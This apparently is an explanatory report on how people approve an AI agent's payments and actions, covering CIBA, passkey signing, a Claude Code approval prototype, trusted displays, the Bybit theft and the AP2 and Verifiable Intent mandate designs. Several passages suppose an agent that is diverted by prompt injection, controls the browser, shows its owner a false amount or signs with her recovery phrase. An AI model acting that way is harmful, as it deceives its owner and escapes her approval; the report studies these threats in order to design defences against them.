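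An agent may need approval when its owner is away from the computer it runs on. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), known as CIBA, defines a standard way to ask for approval on a separate device. CIBA suits AI agents because the program that needs approval can start the exchange. It was not written for them, and its examples include a bank teller and a payment terminal.

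The agent's server sends its request directly to the authorization server, bypassing the owner's browser. It proves its identity and identifies the person whose approval is needed. The authorization server immediately returns a random request identifier and an expiry time (120 seconds in the standard's example), and contacts the owner's phone. The agent's server checks every few seconds for her answer or waits for a notification. If she agrees, the agent's server exchanges the identifier for an access token, and the identifier becomes invalid.

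By itself, CIBA ties the user's answer to a specific request but not to a payment. The request can include a "binding message", but this is usually a short code shown on both devices so that the user can see that the two screens belong to the same transaction.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, provides the missing description by adding a structured field for the details of a single transaction. CIBA requests can also carry this field. For the printer, it would contain the type of request, the amount and currency, the payee's name and account number, and a reference. The authorization server uses these details to ask the owner for consent, attaches the approved details to the access token and makes them available to the bank's payment system to enforce.

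The details a customer approves may differ from those the agent requested, for example because she chose on her phone which account to pay from. The bank therefore has to compare the payment order with what she approved, not with the agent's original request.

Auth0, a company that sells login systems, offers this combination for AI agents. Its *Asynchronous Authorization* gives the example of a prompt to approve a 50-dollar payment to a named company. The structured details are optional, however, so a successful CIBA request doesn't show whether the user approved a particular payment or a generic prompt. According to *User Authorization with CIBA*, Auth0 treats every request as a fresh authorization and ignores earlier grants, which is right for approving a single action. But it checks only whether the details are of a permitted type and leaves the service to check their contents. If the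 bank accepts any valid token of the type "payment" without comparing the amounts, an agent with approval to pay 480 euros can still pay 4,800.

A service can also refuse requests that contain too little detail. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), a draft, would let the bank reject such a request and send back the details that the agent's server should include next time. For longer content, Truora's *Approval requests (Consent Gate)* describes a commercial product that sends tables, images and attachments to the user's device through CIBA. The bookshop's post would need something similar, because a one-line message cannot hold the text and the photograph.

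CIBA has one safeguard that doesn't suit agents well. To stop strangers from sending prompts to a user's phone, the authorization server can require a secret code that only the user knows. The agent's server must ask her for the code each time and may not store it, so an agent that works while she is away would have to interrupt her for the code before it could ask for her approval.

After the exchange, the bank has a token from the authorization server but no signature from the owner. The token may be enough for the bank to make the payment, especially if the bank runs that server. In a dispute, though, the token is the server's statement that she agreed, and CIBA doesn't specify how the server must check her identity. The bank can get stronger evidence by putting a digest of the same details into a passkey challenge, so that her phone signs them too.

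### The signing extension and YubiKey 5.8

An ordinary passkey never signs the payment text directly, so checking the signature requires software that understands the passkey format. In *Add "sign" extension*, Lundberg (2024) proposed an addition to the W3C standard that would sign arbitrary data with a separate key associated with the passkey.

Yubico included a preview of this extension in version 5.8 of its security key firmware, released on 21 July 2026. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* states that the YubiKey signs exactly the bytes it receives. The user touches the device once to set up the signing key. A service can then derive any number of public keys from the setup data without the device, and nobody can tell from the public keys alone that they belong to the same YubiKey. The user touches the device again for each signature, which anyone with the matching public key can verify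 using ordinary software.

This makes the signature easier to check, but the signed bytes no longer include the user-presence and user-verification flags, the site digest or a challenge. The bank would have to write the one-time number and the expiry time into the payment text. It also couldn't tell from the signature alone whether anyone touched a device. A YubiKey with this firmware requires a touch, but the bank would need separate evidence that the signing key is in such a device. Lundberg's proposal lists security keys that are "possibly unattended" among its intended uses.

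A YubiKey's signature shows which bytes the key signed and, with good evidence about the device, that someone touched it. But the key has no screen and usually receives only a digest, so the person relies on another device to see what they are approving. An article carried by the FIDO Alliance therefore goes too far when it describes a touch on the new YubiKey as proof that a human consciously authorised a specific action.

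The extension is also unfinished. Yubico tells developers not to use it in production because both it and its algorithm will change, and Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists it as "Preview only". For signatures that have to work today, Yubico's *YubiKey 5.8 Early Access* points to PIV, a smart-card function of the same devices. Delitz's *Passkey Signing* (2026) reports that no stable browser supported the extension as of September 2026. The digital identity wallet wwWallet is one early user, according to the blog self issued (2026).

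W3C is interested in the signing extension but has not adopted it. W3C's *PROPOSED Web Authentication Working Group Charter* (2026), from August, includes this kind of signing in the group's planned work and names agentic AI as one use. Yubico has proposed the extension for Level 4 of the passkey standard, which is expected in the last quarter of 2028, according to the charter. By August, W3C had not yet published a first draft of Level 4. W3C's *Passkey Document Signing Community Group* page, from a separate group formed that month to develop document signing with passkeys, describes the extension as still "under discussion".

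For the printer's payment, the bank is better off using an ordinary passkey and putting the payment digest in the challenge. This works in current browsers, and the phone signs the flags along with the payment. The extension has a clearer advantage for contracts and other documents, because their recipients may want to check a signature without any passkey software.

### Approval at the moment of action in a coding agent

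Coding agents need such approvals too, because many can change access rules or disable users' accounts after a single login. One working prototype adds a passkey check to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the agent attempts a protected administrative action, a gateway between the agent and the system uses a policy to decide whether the action needs fresh approval. If it does, the agent pauses and an identity server issues a passkey challenge.

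Claude Code automatically runs small programs called hooks at certain points. One hook recognises the request, extracts the challenge and starts a script on the programmer's computer. The script asks for approval in the terminal, the text window where the programmer is already working. The programmer approves with a passkey that cannot leave the device. The action goes ahead only after the server verifies the signature, so neither the morning's login nor the agent's own access is enough.

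How much the signature proves to an outsider depends on how the server makes the challenge. If the server computes the challenge from the exact command and its target, the signature covers that command. If the challenge is random, the company can still enforce the approval, but only its own database links the signature to the command.

The prototype also doesn't use a browser, which would normally write the website's name into the client data. If the local script writes that name instead, the server has to trust the script. The programmer has to trust it too, because the approval prompt appears in the same terminal as the agent's output.

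## How can the person be sure that what is shown is what is signed?

A programmer who reads an approval prompt in the agent's own terminal has to trust the terminal, and the bookshop owner has a similar problem. When the bank puts a digest of her payment to the printer in a passkey challenge, her phone signs the digest without displaying the payment. She reads the details elsewhere, perhaps on a web page or in the agent's chat window, and has to trust the software that displays them. If the page shows 48 euros but the bank has prepared a payment of 4,800, her fingerprint approves the 4,800 and the bank doesn't detect the mismatch.

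W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard for online payments, lists three objections to putting payment details in the challenge. The challenge is meant to prevent replay attacks, so W3C considers this a misuse. Each bank would also have to invent its own format. Finally, no rule requires that the user be shown what the challenge contains, although regulators may want evidence that the user saw and agreed to the payment.

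A bank can address the replay objection by including a one-time number, and it can use a private format if it checks only its own customers' signatures. The missing display is harder to solve. As a result, the customer does not know in detail what she is confirming, as Verbücheln (2025) explains in *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a talk for the Swiss security firm cnlab.

Security researchers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that the text a signer sees and the data she signs describe the same action. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to older research on untrusted terminals, including 1993 work on smart cards. A smart card can keep a key safe, but it has no screen, so a customer who puts one into a shop's terminal has to trust the amount the terminal displays. Someone approving an agent's action has the same problem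 unless she has a trusted display, which is a screen whose content the agent cannot write or imitate.

### Communicating through an untrusted computer

*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) works out when a person can communicate securely with a server even when an attacker controls their computer. It uses a graph with four parties: the person, the server, the compromised computer and a trusted device, which can be as simple as a printed sheet of codes. Arrows show who can send messages to whom, and no arrow joins the person and the server directly. The attacker can read, change and invent messages on every arrow to or from the computer, but all the other arrows are secure.

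The person in this model can send, receive and compare messages, join them, pick out parts and make up random values. She cannot encrypt or sign anything in her head. She has a perfect memory, which strengthens the negative results, because what is impossible for her is also impossible for a forgetful person. The protocols that work require her to remember at most three items and the names of the parties.

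A secure channel has to be confidential and authentic. Authenticity matters more for approvals, and it means that whenever the bank accepts a message as the owner's, she communicated that message earlier.

The theorem separates the possible arrangements of arrows into those that allow a secure channel and those that don't. Basin and colleagues give a protocol for the arrangements that do, and prove that no protocol can exist for the rest.

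The person generally needs the trusted device because without it the computer can impersonate her. The computer receives everything the bank sends her and can reply as she would, so the bank gets the same messages as it would from a real approval. A password doesn't prevent this, because once she types it into the computer, the computer can use it to approve a different payment.

The device has to do very little in some cases, such as an internet voting scheme that Basin and colleagues analyse. The election authority gives each voter a sheet with a random code for every candidate. The voter types the code for her candidate into her computer, and the server looks it up. The computer receives the code but can't determine which candidate it stands for, and it can't vote for someone else because it doesn't have the other codes.

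A sheet like this can convey only the messages printed on it. Basin and colleagues distinguish such channels from "originating" channels, which can carry any message the sender makes up. A sheet with one code for "yes" and one for "no" would not protect the printer's payment, because the computer could show the owner 48 euros and attach her "yes" to 4,800. The device has to display the action itself or let her enter it.

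Breckenridge and colleagues extend the theorem to AI agents and find that a trusted device is necessary for secure approval but not sufficient.

The theorem assumes that the device can be trusted. In practice, the bank has to decide which screen to trust. The main options are a window drawn by the browser, a prompt drawn by protected hardware in the phone, and the screen of a separate device.

### Letting the browser show the payment

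Secure Payment Confirmation gives the job to the browser. W3C designed it for online checkouts, where a shop's web page starts the payment and the customer's bank has to approve it:

1. The bank confirms the customer's identity in some other way, for instance with a texted code, and registers a passkey for payments.
2. When she buys something, the bank gives the shop a random challenge and a list of the passkeys that it accepts for her card.
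3. The shop's page passes these to the browser, along with the payee's name or web address, the amount, the currency and a description of the card.
4. The browser displays the payment. The customer can accept it, choose another way to confirm or cancel.
5. If she accepts, the browser writes the payment details into the client data.
6. The authenticator performs user verification, which is compulsory here, and signs. Its signature covers the client data and therefore the payment.
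7. The shop forwards the result to the bank, which checks the signature and compares every signed detail with the payment it expects.

The shop supplies the details that the browser displays, so a dishonest shop can supply false ones. In W3C's example, a shop tells the bank that a purchase costs 100 dollars but has the browser show 1 dollar. The signed data contain the 1 dollar that the customer approved, so the bank can see the mismatch. An agent that requested 4,800 euros from the bank and had the browser display 48 would fail for the same reason. In an ordinary online checkout, the bank has to trust that the shop showed the right amount, and the customer may discover a wrong amount only when she reads her statement.

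The signed data also record some of what the browser could not show. If a bank's logo fails to load, the browser leaves the logo's address blank in those data, so the bank can tell that the customer did not see it. W3C recommends that the bank include the image itself in the request instead of a web address, so that the bank has evidence of which image appeared.

Because a synced passkey can exist on several devices, the browser can optionally create an extra key that stays on one device and use it to sign the same client data. If the bank has seen this key before, the second signature is evidence that the payment came from the same device. W3C treats this signature as an addition to the passkey's, never as a replacement.

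The signed payment data have fields for the payee's name and web address but none for the payee's account number, the date or the invoice reference. This may be enough for a card purchase, where the card network already has the shop on record. For a bank transfer to the printer, it would recreate the missing-field problem. The design doesn't cover posts or messages.

It also relies on the browser. W3C promises that a malicious website, or malicious code on an honest website, cannot skip the display or alter the signed details. That protects a shopper well, but some agents have much more power than a website because they control the browser itself. The draft includes a mode for automated tests in which the browser acts as if the user had seen and accepted the payment. The signature is good evidence of what the user saw only if the browser was working normally and outside the agent's control.

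W3C (2023) announced the design's first Candidate Recommendation, a late stage before a finished standard, on 15 June 2023. The version of 2 July 2026 is still a draft at that stage. To advance, the design needs two independent browser implementations that work together, and the draft mentions only Chrome's. A shop has to use another method when the customer's browser lacks the feature.

Stripe, a payment company, has tried the design twice. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation, Stripe Experiment, and Next Steps* describes the first trial, which took place before the browser feature's design was settled. The trial ran from November 2020 to January 2021 with mostly small and medium-sized shops, and only in Chrome on Macs with a fingerprint sensor. According to a summary by W3C (2023), 8% more purchases went through than with one-time codes, and customers authenticated more than three times as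 fast. Fraud was negligible with both methods.

In the second trial, from March to September 2023, Stripe (2023) found that authentication succeeded about 7 percentage points more often when it offered Secure Payment Confirmation and ordinary passkey checks. These results were preliminary and don't separate the effect of the browser's display from that of the passkey. Both trials give shops a good reason to adopt the method, since abandoned purchases cost them money. Neither trial's figures show whether customers would have noticed a wrong amount.

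### Letting protected hardware draw the prompt

With Google's Android Protected Confirmation, available on some phones with Android 9 or later, the bank did not even have to trust the phone's operating system. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes a design that puts both the prompt and the control over the key in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs separately from Android. Software that took over Android still could not alter the prompt.

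For the payment to the printer, the bank's app would first create a key that signs only confirmed prompts. The bank would check that the phone's attestation for the key included this restriction. The bank would then send a one-time number, and the app would request a prompt such as "Pay 480 euros to the printer?"

The protected area displayed the text. On the phones described in Nok Nok's *Android Protected Confirmation and FIDO* (2018), the user would confirm by pressing the power button twice. The protected area then issued a confirmation token as proof to the phone's key system that the user had confirmed this message. With this token, the app could use the key to sign the displayed text together with the bank's number. According to Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*, the aim is high confidence that the user saw the text, even if an attacker has compromised the core of Android.

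The bank still had to read the signed text. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* warns that the user confirmed only the prompt. An app could attach other data, such as an account number, and the phone would sign that too, but the bank must never assume that the added data agrees with the prompt. The safest check was for the bank to generate the sentence "Pay 480 euros to the printer?" itself and compare it with the signed text, character by character.

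Google also tried to prevent accidental approvals. Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* prohibits notifications from covering the prompt and requires the phone to ignore any input for at least one second after the prompt appears. Without that delay, someone typing a message when the prompt appeared could confirm a payment by accident. An incoming call cancels the prompt.

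The design had drawbacks. The prompt could be unavailable while accessibility services were running, which could shut out blind people who depend on a screen reader. The phone also rejected prompts that were too long, so the bookshop's post might not fit, though a payment would. Pressing a button twice also proves no more about the person than touching a security key.

Phone makers had a different complaint, which Johnson explains in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, an undated note on a change to Android's code. Each maker had to write and maintain a substantial amount of code for its own devices inside the protected area, and the makers could not share one implementation. Few app developers used the feature, because Android already offered keys that work only after a fingerprint or PIN check. Johnson acknowledges that these keys are less secure than the protected prompt,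 though more widespread. A similar notice in OmniROM's *Merge "Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation" into main* calls the keys only "a partial replacement". These keys can prove that the phone checked a fingerprint, but not what was on the screen at the time.

Bires undid Johnson's change in *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* because the change had deprecated the feature only in part and by accident. Google's reference page for developers still carried no warning in February 2026. By October, Breckenridge and colleagues described the feature as deprecated, for the same reasons of low adoption and high maintenance costs. It was probably the closest that ordinary phones have come to "what you see is what you sign". It failed commercially, and the stated reasons did not include a technical flaw.

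### A separate device with its own screen

A hardware wallet is a small device that keeps the keys to a person's cryptocurrency and has its own screen and buttons or touchscreen. The computer prepares a transaction and sends it to the wallet. Software on the wallet works out what the transaction would do and displays it. The owner compares this with what she intended, and the wallet signs only after she presses a button. The signature goes back through the computer, which never holds the key and can't draw on the wallet's screen.

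The wallet's screen is trustworthy only if the wallet's software is. Breckenridge and colleagues explain how Ledger, a wallet manufacturer, protects that software. On the Ledger Nano X, a secure chip checks the software that runs the screen and buttons each time the device starts. On the Flex and Stax models, the secure chip controls the touchscreen directly. All three could sign approvals for a bank, but somebody would have to write an app to do it, because installed apps determine what the wallets display and sign.

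Most apps on a Ledger use keys derived from a recovery phrase, a list of words that lets the owner restore them if she loses the device. Anyone with the phrase can recreate the keys in ordinary software. If the bookshop owner gave her phrase to the agent, the agent could sign without the device, and the bank could not tell the difference. A key that the device generates itself and never releases avoids this problem.

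Some banks already issue devices that come closer to what is needed for an approval, such as the Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen and a keypad. The bank writes the payment details into the passkey challenge, and the Talisman displays them and signs after the customer enters her PIN on the device. W3C considers this a misuse of the challenge, but here the customer can see the details on the device that signs them. For a bank willing to buy the hardware, this seems a better solution to the display problem than waiting for more browsers to support Secure Payment Confirmation. But customers have to carry the device, and its small screen suits a payee and an amount better than a long post with a photograph.

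### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several authorised people to sign each transfer. The signers, including the chief executive, believed they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

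Investigators working for Bybit found that the attackers had altered the web interface of Safe{Wallet}, the service the signers used to view and approve transactions. The signers saw a routine transfer on their screens, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

The right people had themselves signed with known keys, and their signatures covered the exact transaction that went through. The proof of approval failed only because the display was false. Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest or careless employee, but it didn't help here because all the signers relied on the same interface. A second signer adds protection against a false screen only if she checks the transaction through different software.

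The signers also had hardware wallets, which gave them a trusted display. But for this kind of transaction the devices showed long codes instead of a readable description. The industry calls approving a transaction this way blind signing. A person can compare such a code with one computed on an independent computer, but she can't tell from the code alone that the transaction transfers control of the wallet. "What you see is what you sign" was true of the hardware wallets only in the narrow sense that they displayed data from the real transaction, which was of little use to people who could not read it.

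Bank payments are easier to display truthfully, because a payee, an account number and an amount fit on a small screen and mean the same to everyone. More complicated actions, such as changing who may use an account, need software on the trusted device to translate them into plain words. If the device can't do that, refusing to sign is safer.

### Comparing the devices people already have

Most customers will approve an agent's actions with a device they already own. To judge what it can expect from each device, a service can check whether the device shows the action, requires a physical act that software can't perform, and can prove where it keeps its key. Breckenridge and colleagues classified several kinds of device on similar points but did not include phone passkeys, so the entries for those follow from the W3C rules and the attestation problems of synced passkeys.

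| Device | Does it show the action? | Does it need a physical act? | Can it prove where its key is kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | Sometimes, if the bank includes the details, but others can imitate the sender | No, software with access to the messages can use the code | No, the phone holds no signing key |
| Push-approval app | Usually, if the service sends the details | Usually not, because a tap on the screen is enough | Rarely |
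| Security key without a screen | No | Yes, a touch | Yes, through the manufacturer's attestation |
| Phone passkey | Not by itself | Usually, a fingerprint, face or PIN check | Often not, especially if it is synced |
| Hardware wallet | Yes, if its software can interpret the action | Yes, a button or a protected touchscreen | Yes, on models with attestation and a suitable app |

A text message can show the owner that she is about to pay the printer 480 euros, but the code in it proves only that the message was read. If her agent handles her messages, the agent may have read it. A security key provides good evidence that it was touched and of where its private key is kept, but it doesn't show the owner what she is approving. Using both would not fully solve the problem, because the touch would still not be tied to the text she read.

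Push-approval apps provide less assurance than they appear to. The owner sees a message on her phone and taps "Approve", much as she would on a hardware wallet. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that these apps typically tie the approval to an identifier chosen by the service, not to the text she saw. The service may know what the identifier refers to, but an outsider has to trust the service about that. Many of the apps also allow weaker methods, such as texted codes, if the usual one fails. A service that accepts these has to judge the approval by the weakest method it allows.

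A bank could build something stronger into its own app using customers' current phones. Both Android and iOS let an app keep its key in protected hardware and can supply an attestation. Android can also make that hardware require a fingerprint for each signature, and can report to the bank whether the operating system appears intact. Apple's attestation covers the app and the key but not the operating system, so the bank has to assume that nobody has tampered with the operating system.

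The owner would then read "480 euros to the printer" in the bank's app and approve it with her fingerprint, and the phone would sign those details. The bank would still depend on Google's or Apple's software to display them accurately. If a transfer is large enough to make an attack on a particular phone worthwhile, the bank has good reason to require a separate device that shows the payment in words the customer can read.

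## How do signed mandates record approval of an agent's purchases?

If an agent's owner approves a payment in her bank's app, the bank can check that approval. When the agent buys from an online shop, the shop, its payment processor and the card network also want to know that she agreed, but they can't see into the app, so they need a record that all of them can check. In September 2025, Google announced a design for such a record, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). It is built around mandates, which are signed records of what a person allowed an agent to buy or pay.

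According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, payment systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. If an agent makes a wrong purchase, the user, the agent's developer, the shop and the card issuer could all blame each other. AP2's designers want signed proof of what the user intended, because a language model's account of the user's wishes may be wrong. They also want a single standard, because a small shop could hardly afford to support a different system for every agent.

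Google released the current version of AP2, 0.2, when it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. The 25 August 2026 version of the *AP2 Mandates Extension*, part of a related online shopping standard called UCP, still builds on 0.2. Older descriptions of AP2 may use the names from version 0.1. In that version, an Intent Mandate set the conditions for purchases made in the user's absence, and a Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of a specific basket. Version 0.2 uses a Checkout Mandate for both. The Payment Mandate kept its name, but in 0.1 it mainly showed the card network and card issuer that an agent had taken part and whether the user was present.

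### Five roles, one of them closed to language models

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

| Role | What it does | May a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase | Yes, AP2 expects this |
| Merchant | Sets the prices and completes the checkout | Yes |
| Credential Provider, such as a digital wallet | Supplies the means of payment | Yes |
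| Merchant Payment Processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Yes |
| Trusted Surface | Shows the user what she is about to sign and obtains her consent | No |

The Trusted Surface is AP2's version of a trusted display. It must run on deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input, and may not use a language model for any of its work. The other roles may use language models, but must also run AP2's checks in deterministic code.

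This rule exists because, according to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads diverts it from its owner's instructions. AP2 therefore treats every agent, including the owner's own, as a possible attacker. If a language model wrote the consent screen, it could show the owner the wrong price.

AP2's *Implementation Considerations* allows the Trusted Surface to be a wallet, a card issuer's app, a browser or a phone's own software. It can also be a part of the shopping agent's app that uses no language model, so the rule doesn't require a separate device. An owner who approves purchases in the agent's app has to trust a window that the agent's maker controls.

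### One purchase, two mandates

Suppose the printer starts taking orders through an online shop that supports AP2, and the owner's agent orders another batch of posters for 480 euros. The shop first signs the checkout, a list of the items, prices and total. By signing, the printer signals that he will supply the posters on those terms, and the agent can't invent a discount. The signed checkout then gets its own digest:

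checkout digest = digest(checkout with the shop's signature)

This digest goes into two mandates. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines the first, which authorises the purchase of these items. The agent sends this mandate, which contains the signed checkout, to the shop. The second, the Payment Mandate, authorises the payment and contains the payee, amount and card. It goes to the Credential Provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network.

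The designers split the record for privacy. The card network can see that the owner paid the printer 480 euros, but not what the posters advertise. Anyone who obtains both mandates can confirm that they belong together by checking that they contain the same digest.

After accepting or rejecting the mandates, the shop signs a Checkout Receipt and the processor signs a Payment Receipt. Each receipt contains the result and a digest of the corresponding mandate. The receipts are good evidence of how the shop and the processor responded, but they add no evidence about whether the owner approved. They are not approval receipts of the kind Schrock proposes, because the owner doesn't sign them.

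### When the owner is present

In what AP2 calls human-present mode, the owner approves the final purchase herself:

1. The agent fills the basket, and the shop returns the signed checkout for 480 euros.
2. The agent chooses one of her cards, writes the contents of both mandates and passes them to the Trusted Surface.
3. The Trusted Surface displays the purchase, checks her identity, for example by fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
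4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the Credential Provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its current checkout and starts the payment.
6. The processor verifies the Payment Mandate, and the shop and the processor issue their receipts.

The digests bind her approval to this exact order. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this mode, since the owner is there to approve the final purchase anyway. AP2's main advantage is that several companies receive a record of her approval that they can check.

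The mandates don't remove the display problem. In an example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, an agent asks a user's wallet to approve the purchase of a rabbit for 150 dollars. The agent sends the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates to sign as separate pieces of data. Both give the same price, but if they differed, a wallet that didn't compare them could show one price and sign another. AP2 requires the Trusted Surface to display the contents of the mandates, so a careful wallet would either compare the two or generate the screen from the mandates.

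### When the owner is absent

In human-absent mode, which AP2 calls "human not present", the owner signs limits and the agent signs the purchase. Suppose she needs a set of ten folding chairs for the reading. The set costs 229 euros, and she expects a sale this afternoon, while she is serving customers. She tells the agent to buy one set before 18:00, from either a furniture shop or an office supplier, if the price falls to 200 euros or less.

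The agent repeats back what it has understood and writes the limits into a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. AP2 calls these mandates open because they don't yet refer to a particular purchase. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and both can contain the expiry time. The owner reads the limits on the Trusted Surface and approves them with her fingerprint, and the Trusted Surface then signs the mandates.

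At 15:20 the furniture shop lowers its price to 189 euros. The agent requests a signed checkout and writes two closed mandates, which refer to this purchase only. It signs them with its own key and includes a digest of the open mandates, so that nobody can combine the purchase with a different set of limits. The Credential Provider and the shop each receive the open and the closed version of their mandate. They check the signature on the limits, the agent's signature on the purchase, and whether the purchase stays within the limits:

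| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Who can catch the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One set from the furniture shop for 189 euros at 15:20 | Passes | |
| One set from the office supplier for 215 euros | Fails, too expensive | Credential Provider |
| One set from a third shop for 150 euros | Fails, shop not on the list | Credential Provider and shop |
| One set from the furniture shop for 189 euros at 18:30 | Fails, limits expired | Credential Provider and shop |
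| Two sets from the furniture shop for 95 euros each | Fails, wrong quantity | Shop |
| A set of garden chairs from the furniture shop for 120 euros | Fails, wrong item | Shop |

For the set at 215 euros, the Credential Provider would refuse to issue a payment token and would send the agent a signed receipt with an error. The agent could then look for a cheaper set or ask the owner to approve this one herself.

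Only the shop can catch a wrong item or quantity at the time of purchase, because the privacy rule normally keeps the list of items from the Credential Provider. The shop isn't ideal to do this check because it wants to make the sale, though it also risks having to take the chairs back. In a dispute, someone else can repeat the check using the Checkout Mandate.

A shop can also require the owner's direct approval. If it can't verify that a purchase meets her limits, it sends back an error that the agent can treat as a request for that approval. Under AP2, shops should reject any kind of limit that their software doesn't recognise, which is safer than ignoring it.

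### What the limits leave open

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a person can set on payments, including a price range, permitted payees and cards, a range of dates, a number of repeat purchases and a total budget. In the Checkout Mandate, the person can limit the shops and the items. A program can easily check these limits, but people often want things that are harder to express as limits. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. A program can check the price, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if somebody turns that into a list of acceptable tickets.

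The agent does this translation, so its misunderstandings can end up in the limits. If it chooses the wrong model of chair, the owner has to notice the mistake on the Trusted Surface before she signs. Checking there may not be enough, because she reads product names while the shop compares product numbers. A well-designed Trusted Surface would look up each number in the shop's catalogue and display the name it finds there.

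AP2 is also weak against repeat purchases, because it relies first on the agent to prevent them, whereas the bank could check its own record of used numbers. The agent's deterministic code must not sign another purchase under the same limits until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier one. The Credential Provider, the card network and the processor may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A faulty agent could therefore buy one set of chairs for 189 euros from the furniture shop and another for 195 euros from the office supplier. Each purchase would pass on its own, but the owner would pay 384 euros for two sets when they wanted only one.

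A total budget works only if somebody adds up the earlier purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend 300 dollars a month on groceries. The first three purchases may be fine and the fourth exceed the limit, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework for this problem on 1 September 2026. It proposes shared "Intent Services", where shops and card issuers could look up a consumer's instructions and their current status. Such a lookup would also help if the owner changed her mind about the chairs at 15:00, because her signature from the morning can't show that she still wanted them at 15:20. EMVCo took comments until 30 September, and nobody has to adopt the framework yet.

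AP2 also has some inconsistencies that need fixing, as is normal in a draft. The price cap is supposed to be a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition has a cap of 100.50. Programs can't apply a person's limits correctly unless they use the same unit. If one program wrote 20,000 cents and another read it as 20,000 euros, the owner's cap on the chairs would be a hundred times too high. Another inconsistency, noted in UCP, is in the rules about which kinds of signature a shop may use for the checkout.

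### Whose signature is it?

AP2 describes two ways to sign for the owner. In the first, she has a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts, such as her bank, and her wallet signs the mandates with the credential's private key. She can use the same credential with many agents, and a shop doesn't need to know any of them. In the second, the company that provides the agent obtains her consent and signs with its own key. This is simpler because nobody has to issue a credential first, but each shop has to decide which agent companies to trust.

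The choice makes a large difference to what the record proves:

| Mode | Who signs | Whose key signs the limits | Whose key signs the final purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner present | Her wallet | There are no limits | The owner's |
| Owner present | The agent's provider | There are no limits | The provider's |
| Owner absent | Her wallet | The owner's | The agent's |
| Owner absent | The agent's provider | The provider's | The agent's |

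If the provider signs, no signature in the record is made with the owner's key. UCP states that the shop "trusts the platform's signature implies user consent." The provider has to keep its key away from the agent and use it only after the owner has consented on a Trusted Surface. But an outsider has to trust that the provider did both, as in Schrock's example of an operator that signs for its customers.

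In AP2's sample of a purchase made in the user's absence, the user allows an agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to 200 dollars within an hour, and the agent signs a purchase for 199 dollars about 20 seconds later. The key that signed the limits is labeled "agent-provider-key-1". The sample includes the card's last four digits, but it has no field for the user's name or for how anyone checked her identity. The record is strong evidence that the agent stayed within the recorded limits, but much weaker evidence that a person chose them.

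A shop can tell from the key whether a provider signed for the user. It is harder to judge how independent the companies in the record are, because AP2 allows one company to hold several roles, even all five. The shop's signature on the checkout is useful evidence against the agent's provider because the shop is normally a different company with its own interests. But if a large retailer runs the agent, the consent screen, the shop and the payment processing, every signature may come from that retailer. An outsider would then have little more reason to believe the record than the retailer's own log.

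When a customer disputes a purchase, AP2's designers expect the card network to compare the complaint with the signed Checkout Mandate. The specification covers how to verify the mandates and receipts together, but leaves out how to handle disputes, how long anyone must keep the records, and how others can obtain them. If the card network holds only the Payment Mandate, it has to get the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent, and AP2 doesn't yet define an automatic way to request it.

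AP2 also overstates what verified mandates prove when it describes them as evidence of what the user and each role saw. What the user saw depends on the Trusted Surface, and the weight of this evidence in a dispute depends on the law and the card network's rules.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

The payment company Mastercard developed a second design together with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification at version 0.1, has the same two modes but arranges the signatures in layers:

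| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider of the user's payment credential | Her email address, the last four digits of her card and her device's public key | About a year |
| 2, user present | Her device | The final purchase | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | Her device | Her limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent only | The agent | The final purchase, in one part for the card network and one for the shop | About 5 minutes |

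Each layer names the key that must sign the next one. In the chair example, the card network could follow the chain from the credential provider to the owner's device, then to her limits, and then to the agent's purchase. The main difference from AP2 is that the user's device signs layer 2 in both of the specification's modes. In AP2's second method, the agent's provider signs for the user, which is weaker evidence that the approval came from the user.

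The strength of a signed mandate as evidence of approval depends on the device. According to a summary on the FIDO Alliance website, the consumer must complete a biometric step before an agent can buy anything. But Mastercard leaves key management outside the specification, so a shop would still need an attestation or other evidence about the phone and its key.

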